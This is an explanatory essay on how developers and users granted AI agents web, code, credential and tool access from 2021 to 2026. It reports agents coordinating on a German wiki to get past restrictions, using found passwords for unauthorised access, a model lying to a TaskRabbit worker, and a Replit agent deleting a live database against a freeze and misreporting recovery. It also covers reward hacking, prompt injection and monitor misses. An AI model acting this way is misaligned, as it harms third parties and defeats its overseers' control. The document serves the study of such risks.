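# Giving AI systems internet access, tools and compute before their safety is settled, and who decides

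## What access means, and why many expected it to be withheld

In early September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that some of its AI agents had used a little-known German wiki as a message board while working on a web research task. The group that discovered this found about 18,000 posts, in which the agents shared answers and worked on getting past their restrictions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

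An AI model by itself turns input into output, usually text. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, takes in the result and chooses again. Tool use is when a model calls outside software, such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. Access is everything an AI system can reach or use through tools: the internet, code execution, files, credentials, money, other agents and processors. Since 2021, developers, testers and users have given AI systems more and more access without an agreed way to show that doing so was safe.

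Access differs from scope, which is the set of targets and actions that a task's instructions allow. The agents on the German wiki had a research task, but their connection also let them post.

### The kinds of access

Even reading the web, which looks like the mildest kind of access, adds risk. A mistake by a model with no connection hurts no one until a person acts on it. Live internet access, the ability to send requests to real websites and services, exposes the model to whatever strangers have published, including text planted to mislead it. Each request also sends some information out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recognized this in 2002 when he listed "input-only access" to an internet connection that can send requests freely among the things that "a real AI could obviously use to get loose". Developers can keep information from getting out this way by using an offline web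 cache, a stored copy of web pages that a model can search without contacting the real sites, but some pages will be out of date and others missing.

Writing to the web covers posts, edits, forms and purchases. An error affects somebody else's property and remains until that person fixes it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters finding that OpenAI's agents had used ten further websites to communicate, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, against the instructions of their evaluation. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic halted live internet access for its internal evaluations after its model Claude exploited software flaws and submitted a form without authorisation. Reading and writing are hard to separate in practice because both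 use the same connection, and telling a model only to read does not change what the connection allows.

Running code lets a model act faster, so a script can repeat one mistake ten thousand times before anyone checks. The model can also write itself tools that nobody gave it. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the model's actions can affect.

Credentials (passwords, keys, payment details) let an agent act with the account holder's authority. A service generally treats anyone who sends a valid login as the account holder, so it processes the agent's mistakes as that person's decisions. An agent with permission to read the web can also find credentials there and use them to gain access that nobody granted it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that agents had used log-in information they found on the web to access data from the US Census Bureau,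 according to Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*.

An agent that can start or message other agents can multiply an error. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, and a shortcut one copy finds can spread to the rest if it can write somewhere they can read. Roughly 700 agents took part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

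The number of processors available limits how long an AI system can work, how many attempts it can make at a task and how many agents can run at once. Using more processors in training can also produce a more capable model. A cap on tokens, the fragments of text developers use to measure a model's work, is crude, but it limits the system even when nobody has noticed a problem.

### The box

Much of the early argument about AI risk assumed that developers would grant almost no such access. According to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sceptics around 2010 objected that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. They said its builders would surely seal it off and let it deal only with trained, suspicious gatekeepers. The people who worried about AI mostly accepted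 this for the sake of argument and disputed whether the confinement would work.

Yudkowsky had tested one part of the dispute by role play. He played the AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they talked over a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused to release the AI, Yudkowsky paid a small sum. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 that July, both released the AI. The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards exclude real-world bribes and count only a voluntary release, so the AI player cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words. The gatekeeper must also keep talking, and both sides must keep everything except the outcome secret.

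Because of the secrecy, nobody outside the games can say which argument worked, or whether it would work on a gatekeeper with more at stake than $20. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He won the two famous games, but *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later ones for larger stakes, of which he won the first and lost the other two. Three releases in five games, with a human playing the AI, are a reason not to rely entirely on one person's resolve, but they don't show how often a machine would succeed.

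*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the most restricted design that still seemed worth building, an "Oracle AI" that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. One difficulty is that somebody has to act on the answers. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical go-between named Alice, the only person allowed to talk to the AI, who is supposed to turn its designs into new technology. She will end up doing things she does not fully understand, and at that point the system is acting in the world through her.

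In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher, treated isolation as one of several ways to control an AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the methods he called capability control. Boxing minimises the contact between the AI and the outside world. Stunting limits its faculties or its information. Tripwires are tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection, which means shaping what the system is trying to do, and which most people now call alignment. He told Popular Science for *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* that keeping an AI off the internet might help in the early stages, but that nobody should expect to keep it contained "forever, or even for a short time". An essay on Bostrom's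 argument from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, stresses that either kind of method has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be too late to impose one.

Not everyone accepted this. According to the same reading-group summary, Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book mostly favourably, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simply cutting the power, at the power station if necessary. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called it an engineering problem, saying that if people dislike what an AI does, they will change it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said much the same about the 2026 breakouts, which he described as probably "as simple as engineering".

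Neither side said much about the possibility that a developer would supply the connection itself. The agents on the German wiki did not have to persuade anyone to give them access.

### Why developers opened it

*If Anyone Builds It* calls a sealed AI "safe, but useless". An AI that reads a customer's email and searches the web can earn more than one that does neither. Competition strengthens the incentive to grant access. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI box experiment* argued that whoever restricts its AI less is likely to have the more effective one, so somebody will probably loosen the constraints.

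The book's website goes further and claims that once people let an AI affect the world in order to use it, they lose the safety of isolating it, which is too strong a claim, at least for systems short of superintelligence. An agent with an offline web cache and no credentials is useful for a good deal of research and can do much less damage than one with a live browser and somebody's password. The argument does rule out a useful AI with no access at all, but developers and users still have to decide how much access a given task needs.

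By 2023, people discussing how laboratories should box their models had raised a more practical objection, that a model meant to use tools has to practise with them during training. A developer can hardly teach a model to query live web sources or call outside services on a machine with no connection to either. Training with real tools also blurs the line between training and internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models, often unreleased, for its own work. In both, a model acts through real tools before anyone has finished checking it. Stored pages and imitation services can partly replace the real ones, so isolation may still be possible, but it makes this training harder.

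Training with tools carries a separate risk called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training or testing by unintended means. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so if the easiest way to score well involves leaving the sandbox, training can reward a model for finding a way out. According to ITPro, OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame for their summer incidents on small operational mistakes that left a way to get online, and on very difficult or impossible tasks that drove the agents to "cheat".

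If Anyone Builds It is out of date in saying that AIs do not get internet access while training. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training with tools after a research agent got out of its restricted internet sandbox and reached an outside agent, as Big Technology reported.

### What "settled" could mean

There is no agreed standard for when a system's safety is settled enough to give it access. The nearest thing to a common vocabulary comes from work on safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts these arguments for AI into inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), control (it could not do so given the measures around it), trustworthiness (it behaves well although it could do substantial harm) and deference (credible AI advisers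 vouch for it).

Its threshold is catastrophe, and 18,000 posts on someone's wiki would fall far short of that. For decisions about access, it also helps to divide control into containment and monitoring, because they fail in different ways. We can set deference aside for now, since it presupposes AI advisers already established as safe. That leaves four possible meanings of "settled".

The simplest argument that access is safe is that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. To test this, evaluators often run a safeguards-off evaluation, in which they remove release safeguards, such as the classifiers that block misuse, and measure what the model can do without them. The result applies only to that model with those tools, so a new version or a new tool reopens the question. Testers also have to give the model tools before they know whether it can do harm with them. OpenAI's agents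 broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

Someone might instead mean that containment holds, whatever the model can do. The weakness, as a commenter on *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* pointed out, is that we know what the box is designed to do but not what it does. According to Tom's Guide, Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced incidents in 2026 to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Huang may well be right that containment is an engineering problem. If so, the evidence has to come from checking the running sandbox, because a diagram of it shows very little about whether it holds.

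Monitoring starts from the assumption that some failures will happen. A monitor is an automated system that checks a model's actions, and often its reasoning, and flags or blocks some of them. Blocking an action before it runs can prevent harm, while flagging a transcript for someone to read the following week can only help people respond after the fact. The value of either depends on how often the monitor misses failures, which is hard to know because nobody saw the ones it missed.

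Evidence of aligned behaviour would be the most valuable kind, since a system that reliably stays within scope needs fewer other safeguards. It is also the hardest to get. Bostrom argued that developers could not rely on watching how an AI behaves, because an AI that knows it is being watched has reason to behave well. He proposed tripwires to try to get around this problem.

One incident shows how much results can differ between these standards. In January 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise against a practice target. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model accidentally broke the target, identified the task as now impossible and tried to abort. A fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times. An assessor testing whether the model would give up on an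 impossible task would have passed it.

However, the sandbox had a way out. The model found a third party's machine, wrote that it believed the machine was part of the exercise, and used a password stored there to gain administrator rights. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when its token budget ran out. Anthropic later had an AI agent search 141,000 transcripts, but the agent missed the case. Staff came across the transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Whether the model was misaligned or honestly mistaken about its scope is open to argument, but the effect on the machine's owner was the same either way.

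### Who might decide

In practice, at least seven parties can grant, refuse or shut off access, whereas in Yudkowsky's game a single gatekeeper controlled the box.

A company's leadership can grant access for whole classes of work, and a research team decides what a particular test or training run can reach. A testing partner can also grant access on a developer's behalf, sometimes by accident. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that Irregular, an independent testing firm, had misconfigured an evaluation and inadvertently given Meta's model internet access. Customers that build products on a model connect it to their own systems. Individual users install an agent, give it passwords and answer permission prompts, which ask them to approve an action before the agent takes it.

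The owner of a website can try to keep agents out, but often learns of them only afterwards. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations by September 26, 2026 that its models might have affected them. Governments can legislate, investigate or summon people, as the Australian Senate did when it called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. Some laboratories have also begun to promise a place for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the laboratory with access to its models, data and staff. The evaluator's power to stop anything depends on the terms of the arrangement.

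Yudkowsky's rules distinguish the right to let the AI out from the physical ability to do so, and treat the night janitor with a cellphone, who has only the ability, as a separate problem. The misconfigured tests of 2026 look more like the janitor's case than the gatekeeper's. Somebody left a connection open, and the people entitled to decide learned of it afterward, about seven months later in the Opus 4.6 case. When access needs to be closed, a developer can halt a run at once but may not know that it should. The owner of a wiki who finds thousands of strange posts knows that something is wrong but cannot reach the machine sending them.

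## From WebGPT to ChatGPT plugins: developers connect their models to the web, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI connected a language model to the live web in 2021, while still training it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe teaching GPT-3, then the company's main text model, to answer long questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. They also discussed the safety of the connection in three paragraphs and judged the risk to be very low, partly because the model was weak.

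### What WebGPT could reach

WebGPT browsed the web through software that turned each page into plain text and accepted one command at a time from a short list. The model could send a search to Microsoft's Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software ignored any other output but still counted it towards a maximum number of actions, which was 100 in the published evaluations. After each command the model started afresh from a written summary, which was its only memory of what it had already done.

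Nothing on that list let the model type in a web address, fill in a form, log in or run code. The software also removed results from Reddit and Quora and blocked pages that overlapped too closely with the question, but this was to stop the model copying answers, not for security.

The researchers worried most about web forms. They wrote that a model that could use them might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if the people who demonstrated the browser never did this, training that rewarded good answers would probably reinforce it if the model happened to try it. This is reward hacking, and the same worry applies to the best-performing version of WebGPT, which made 64 attempts at each question and kept the one that a second model, trained on human preferences, ranked highest. An attempt with a forged reference could well have been ranked highest.

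Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT would not do such damage because it could only send searches and follow existing links, which gave it no direct way to edit anything, and because it seemed far too weak to turn that limited access into wider access. They granted that a capable enough system could do so, citing Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society*. They added that as models improve, developers should face a heavier burden of proof before giving them web access, "even at train time", and that tripwire tests could help catch bad behaviour early.

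This argument is convincing for a 2021 model, but it has gaps. It assumes that following a link changes nothing on the website. When a browser follows a link, it sends a GET request, which by convention should only fetch a page. Some site owners ignore this convention, so opening an unsubscribe link, for example, can change a record. The three paragraphs also cover only the model's possible effects on the web and omit what a hostile page might do to the model.

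### GopherCite and its critic

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave its own model less access. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which answers questions and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Software forwards the user's question to Google, fetches the top results and shows the model text from them. The model writes no searches of its own and can only write an answer and pick a quotation.

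A critic on an online forum complained that DeepMind had given GopherCite access to the internet without mentioning the security risks. The critic was right that the paper leaves out security. Its limitations section covers unreliable pages, cherry-picked quotations and contentious claims. But "access to the internet" overstates what GopherCite had. It could not choose a site, follow a link or send its own query, so it was even less able than WebGPT to forge a Wikipedia reference.

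The critic could have pressed harder on the text coming in. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their system, GopherCite, treats its sources as trustworthy and passes documents to the model no matter where they come from. This sometimes led to errors even when the page wasn't malicious. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Because the system could only produce an answer, the worst a bad page could do was misinform the reader. Treating sources as trustworthy is much more dangerous in a system that can send emails or place orders.

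### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI began giving its customers that sort of system on March 23, 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced tools that let the chatbot browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. The announcement cites WebGPT and GopherCite as motivation, and lists Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, and Jacob Menick, who had worked on GopherCite, among its contributors.

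The browsing plugin resembled WebGPT. It could make only GET requests, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some of the risks. The browser ran separately from the company's other systems, relied on Bing to filter harmful pages and limited its request rate. It also gave website owners some say by identifying itself by name and obeying robots.txt, the file in which owners list what automated visitors should not access.

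OpenAI let the model run code in a Python interpreter, inside a sandbox behind a firewall. Users could upload files and download results, but the code could not reach the internet. Each session had limited resources and lasted no longer than the conversation. OpenAI admitted that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

Third-party plugins made the precaution against submitting forms much less effective. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, built the first ones. Each company wrote a description of its service, OpenAI's software showed that description to the model, and the model called the service when a user's request seemed to need it. A model that could not submit an order form on a shop's website could still place an order through the shop's plugin, if the shop had built one that took orders.

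OpenAI presented this as the safer way to connect a model to the outside world, with some justification. A plugin offers a fixed set of operations that a company has agreed to accept, while the owner of an ordinary website has made no such agreement. Most of the remaining limits concerned who could take part. OpenAI started with a small number of developers and paying users, and users chose which plugins to switch on. The announcement does not describe a permission prompt before each action.

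OpenAI disclosed that its red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had found that plugins without safeguards could be used for prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that a model then follows as an instruction. They had also found ways to send fraudulent emails and spam, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information a plugin receives. The company also warned that plugins might cause harm through "mistaken or misaligned actions" in new areas. It described its remedies only in general terms, as restricting risky behaviour and showing users more of what the plugins were doing, so outsiders could not tell how well the remedies worked.

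Third-party plugins did not catch on. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said they had not yet found a market. Willison used browsing and code execution every day but had not kept using any of the third-party plugins. OpenAI has since marked its plugin announcement as outdated.

### What testers knew about GPT-4 acting alone

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, before releasing the model OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether it could operate on its own. ARC ran GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC examined whether such a program, on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies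 of itself and make itself more robust.

The tasks ARC tested included deceiving a particular person into giving up information, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

That finding applied only to the versions ARC had, under the conditions OpenAI set. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks at hand) and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released model had a longer context (the amount of text it can take in at once) and solved problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment of the launched model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it launched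 the model without waiting for either.

OpenAI's guess that GPT-4 was too weak was still probably right. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the company's own tests of a later model on similar tasks, such as using a cloud account to get an open language model running. With suitable tools, GPT-4o completed some of the steps but succeeded in none of 100 trials. But because the test of GPT-4 was incomplete, OpenAI was lucky to be right, and a developer that relies on such luck can't know when it will run out.

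In a famous episode from ARC's work, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and told him that it had a vision impairment.

The press account made this sound like an AI hiring a human on its own initiative. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points instead to "heavy human scaffolding". According to METR's *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC's prompt told the model to hire a person and supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The browsing tool did not exist yet, so a researcher carried out every click by hand and reported back in text. When the model proposed handing another CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that idea with a hint about the worker. The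 puzzle timed out before the last solution arrived, and the researcher stopped there.

GPT-4 needed help and still failed, but nobody had suggested the lie to it. The episode is decent evidence that the model would deceive a stranger when that served its task, though it does little to show that it could carry out a scheme unaided.

The worker was a real person, though METR says it generally simulated the result of any step that might cause harm in the real world. If a model sent an email, for example, researchers intercepted it and one of them wrote the reply. The argument for running some tests with real accounts is that a supervised trial is much less risky than releasing a model whose abilities nobody has measured.

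Tools also changed what testers found, and each plugin added a new combination of model and tools to test. A red teamer working for OpenAI connected GPT-4 to a literature search, chemical databases and a tool for checking whether chemicals could be bought. The model used them to find compounds for sale that resembled a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that someone could try the same with dangerous compounds, and argued that developers should test powerful models together with the tools and people around them.

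### The arguments for and against connecting early

OpenAI argued for connecting its models at this stage because a gradual release would let it study real use, and the resulting problems, before access became widespread. Testers cannot think of everything, and developers can learn from a weak model's mistakes with relatively little harm. However, the failures OpenAI listed came from red teaming before the launch, and the lesson Altman and Willison drew from the release itself was about demand. A few months of light use is too short a trial to dismiss gradual release, but it does suggest that OpenAI could have learned much of what it needed to know without a release.

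Developers also hoped web access would improve answers, but the results were mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were both true and informative 54% of the time, more often than those of any version of GPT-3. GopherCite reached only 22% on the same measure, against 21% for the underlying model without web pages. An answer can match its source and still be false, as with the Red Bull slogan. Web access clearly can help, especially with recent events, but the results from both systems show that sources alone don't make a model reliable.

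The forum critic objected to the precedent. The critic accepted that current models might well be too weak to do much harm, but saw no excuse for getting laboratories used to connecting them to the web. OpenAI had a similar fear about GPT-4 itself, and warned in the system card that competition could lower safety standards and spread "bad norms". Forecasters it recruited predicted that delaying the launch another six months and making it quieter would reduce the competitive pressure. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait the additional six months.

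It is harder to show that OpenAI's example caused what followed. Users soon gave GPT-4 much freer access through Auto-GPT, a program that ran the model in a loop. But OpenAI said many developers were already experimenting with ideas like plugins before the launch, so they might have connected the models anyway. A leading laboratory can more plausibly change what its competitors regard as normal.

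Dependence is a problem that develops more slowly. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than they were, so people would rely on them too much. OpenAI expected users to become less watchful as GPT-4's errors became rarer and harder to spot. Companies can become dependent too. Once they have built products around a model's access to the web, removing that access breaks the products, so a developer that granted it as an experiment may find it hard to withdraw. When Anthropic withdrew live internet access in October 2026, it did so for its internal evaluations.

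### A judgement with no expiry date

The more serious problem with the WebGPT argument is that it could stop being valid without anyone noticing. The claim that the model was too weak to widen its own access depended entirely on the model's abilities. The restricted list of commands seems more reliable, since it would prevent even a stronger model from filling in a form as long as the software worked as intended. However, a stronger model would also be better at finding flaws in that software.

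WebGPT's short memory and its cap on actions probably also helped, by making long schemes difficult. The researchers treated these limits as ordinary design choices, and later developers had strong commercial reasons to relax them. GPT-4's longer context, for example, was an improvement that relaxed the limit on memory.

Something close to what they feared about Wikipedia happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents filled a German wiki with posts. The agents were sharing answers rather than inventing references, but they wrote to a public site for the same reason, because it helped with a task. By then some agents had the memory, tools and freedom to post that WebGPT had lacked.

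The paper did not require anyone to repeat the risk assessment. Nakano and colleagues wrote that the burden of proof should rise with capability and suggested tripwire tests as part of that burden, but they did not say what level of capability should prompt a new assessment or who should judge the result. The system card described ARC's missing experiments as necessary for a reliable judgement, but did not make them a condition of release. The plugins announcement did not address the burden of proof.

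To its credit, OpenAI reassessed safety in 2023. It tested the plugins, prevented the browser from submitting forms and kept the code interpreter offline. It also decided for itself how much testing was enough and when to lift each limit. A rule requiring a new assessment for every new model or tool would have applied to GPT-4 with plugins, and the obvious starting point would have been the two experiments that ARC had not yet been able to run.

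## Auto-GPT, coding agents and OpenClaw: access granted by users

In March 2023 OpenAI kept ChatGPT's code interpreter offline, but it also sold programmers access to its models through an API, which let their programs send text to a model and get text back. The programmers decided what their programs did with that text. A week after the plugins announcement, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT, a free program that used the API. The user typed a goal. The program requested a next step from the model, carried it out with a web search or a file on the user's computer, then sent back the result and requested another step.

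Auto-GPT required the user to approve each step except in "continuous mode", which its documentation warned could do things the user would not normally authorise. Little harm came of it, mostly because GPT-4 kept repeating itself and losing track of the goal. But nobody at OpenAI had approved the combination of model and tools. The company could cancel a customer's API key but could not monitor the computer where the tools ran.

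### One command, from proposal to execution

Coding agents made this arrangement part of ordinary work. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work inside a programmer's project, often with access to that person's files and passwords. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and some are stored on a server that colleagues share.

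The model lists the branches, picks the ones that look old and writes a command to delete them from the server. At this point the command is only text. Claude Code, the ordinary software around the model, then checks it against the user's allow, ask and deny rules. A deny rule blocks the command, and an allow rule lets it run at once. If an ask rule applies, or if no rule fits, Claude Code shows the user the command and asks for permission. If the user approves, the computer runs the command with the user's own login, and the shared server deletes the branches. The model then reads the result and proposes the next command.

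In this case the user may have meant only the copies on their own laptop, and the prompt was the last chance to notice the mismatch. But a prompt shows the command, and the user has to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script, which looks routine, though approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

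### Why people stop reading

By default, Claude Code asks for approval of every file change and shell command, so users cannot start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one said that approval prompts defeated the point of a faster tool, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some people therefore turn the prompts off altogether, which programmers call YOLO mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them.

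Other users write standing rules that allow some commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The habit also seems to grow with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of their sessions run entirely on automatic approval, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

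A sandbox is the more careful way to get rid of permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, but adds that this only works if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. Sandboxes are also a nuisance to maintain, because tasks that need the network require exceptions to the sandbox's restrictions.

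It is harder to tell how many of the remaining approvals come from people who read the request. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% in its August 2026 count, but most commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve most of them too. A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may simply disagree with plans more often, but they do seem to read requests that are rare and that they can understand.

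In surveys, many users say they approve permission requests without reading them carefully. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Of the 16 participants in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are.

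For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who check an agent's code line by line, the figure was 61%, and the small difference from the other developers could easily be chance. Developers were most lax about letting an agent reach the internet or outside services, which 36% often approved without close review. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without reading them, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used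 agents. These results give little support to the idea that warning developers will make them review requests more closely. The sample was not representative, however, and the researchers discarded about two thirds of the submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise unusable.

In the most direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

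The 13.6% figure is open to doubt because Anthropic published it to justify a change to its product, and because the testers were not guarding their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, since the stakes were equally low throughout. It could be partly because the people who reach fifty prompts are the ones who click quickly, but it also fits what the interviewees describe.

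People outside software do not seem much stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the out-of-task ones. Another group first wrote their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that reached them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the action came up.

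People don't always object to actions outside the task. The most often approved of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would forgive. Without it, the two approval rates fall to about 32% and 61%. Those rates are still high for actions like reading private messages and posting the user's travel plans in public, although nobody's real messages were at risk. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers separately after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between the groups is weaker evidence than the approval rates themselves.

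### Letting a classifier answer

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an AI classifier answers most of the permission requests. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without a check; version control can undo the edits. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests, unless a narrow rule already covers it. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower pass reasons about those actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent is supposed to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

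In the August experiment, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, one user had asked to "clean up the PR", which does not obviously include overwriting the shared history. Anthropic granted that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

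Since August 14, 2026, it has nevertheless been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that the mode would be extended to most of its Claude apps. The case for this is fairly strong if the alternative is a typical user answering their fiftieth permission prompt. It is much weaker for someone looking after a production database, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The default also gives Anthropic part of a decision that users had been making, even if they made it badly. Anthropic wrote the standard rules about what counts as dangerous, and most users will never read them, although they can edit the rules or switch the mode off.

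### The Replit deletion

Some systems never ask users for approval before acting. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The company lets people program by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent in writing to change nothing without his permission. By his account on X, the agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

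The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked". A model will generate such an explanation whenever asked, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The agent's access explains more than its own account does. Replit let it develop the application using the live application's database, with credentials that could change or delete the data. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which no software enforced.

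The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. He also promised simpler restoration from backups and a planning mode in which users could discuss a project without the agent changing it. Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes because it protects live data whether or not the model follows instructions.

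Yan mentions a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She had relied on the instruction despite knowing more than almost anyone about why one should not.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger, who first called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot. People install it on their own computers, choose which AI model it uses, and connect it to whatever they like, typically mail, calendars, chat apps and a browser. Replit could change its product for every customer at once, but when Steinberger publishes a fix for OpenClaw, each user has to install it.

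Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, found that OpenClaw gives every session more than 15 tools regardless of the task, including one that runs any command on the machine. Summarising a document needs about one of them. They also cite a count of over 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. This count misses private installations and may include abandoned ones, so it doesn't measure the number of users. The exposure is worrying because most personal assistants don't need to accept connections from strangers.

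OpenClaw soon had security failures. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons that other people write and share on a site called ClawHub. Sidik and Rokach, citing the security firm CrowdStrike, report that an attack in early 2026 spread password-stealing software to 20% of the skills there. They also describe a flaw that let a single malicious web page take over an agent and everything it could reach. Both reports are secondhand, and Sidik and Rokach are promoting their own safeguard, but researchers at Cisco and an executive at the password-manager company 1Password also criticised the skills system for lacking a proper sandbox.

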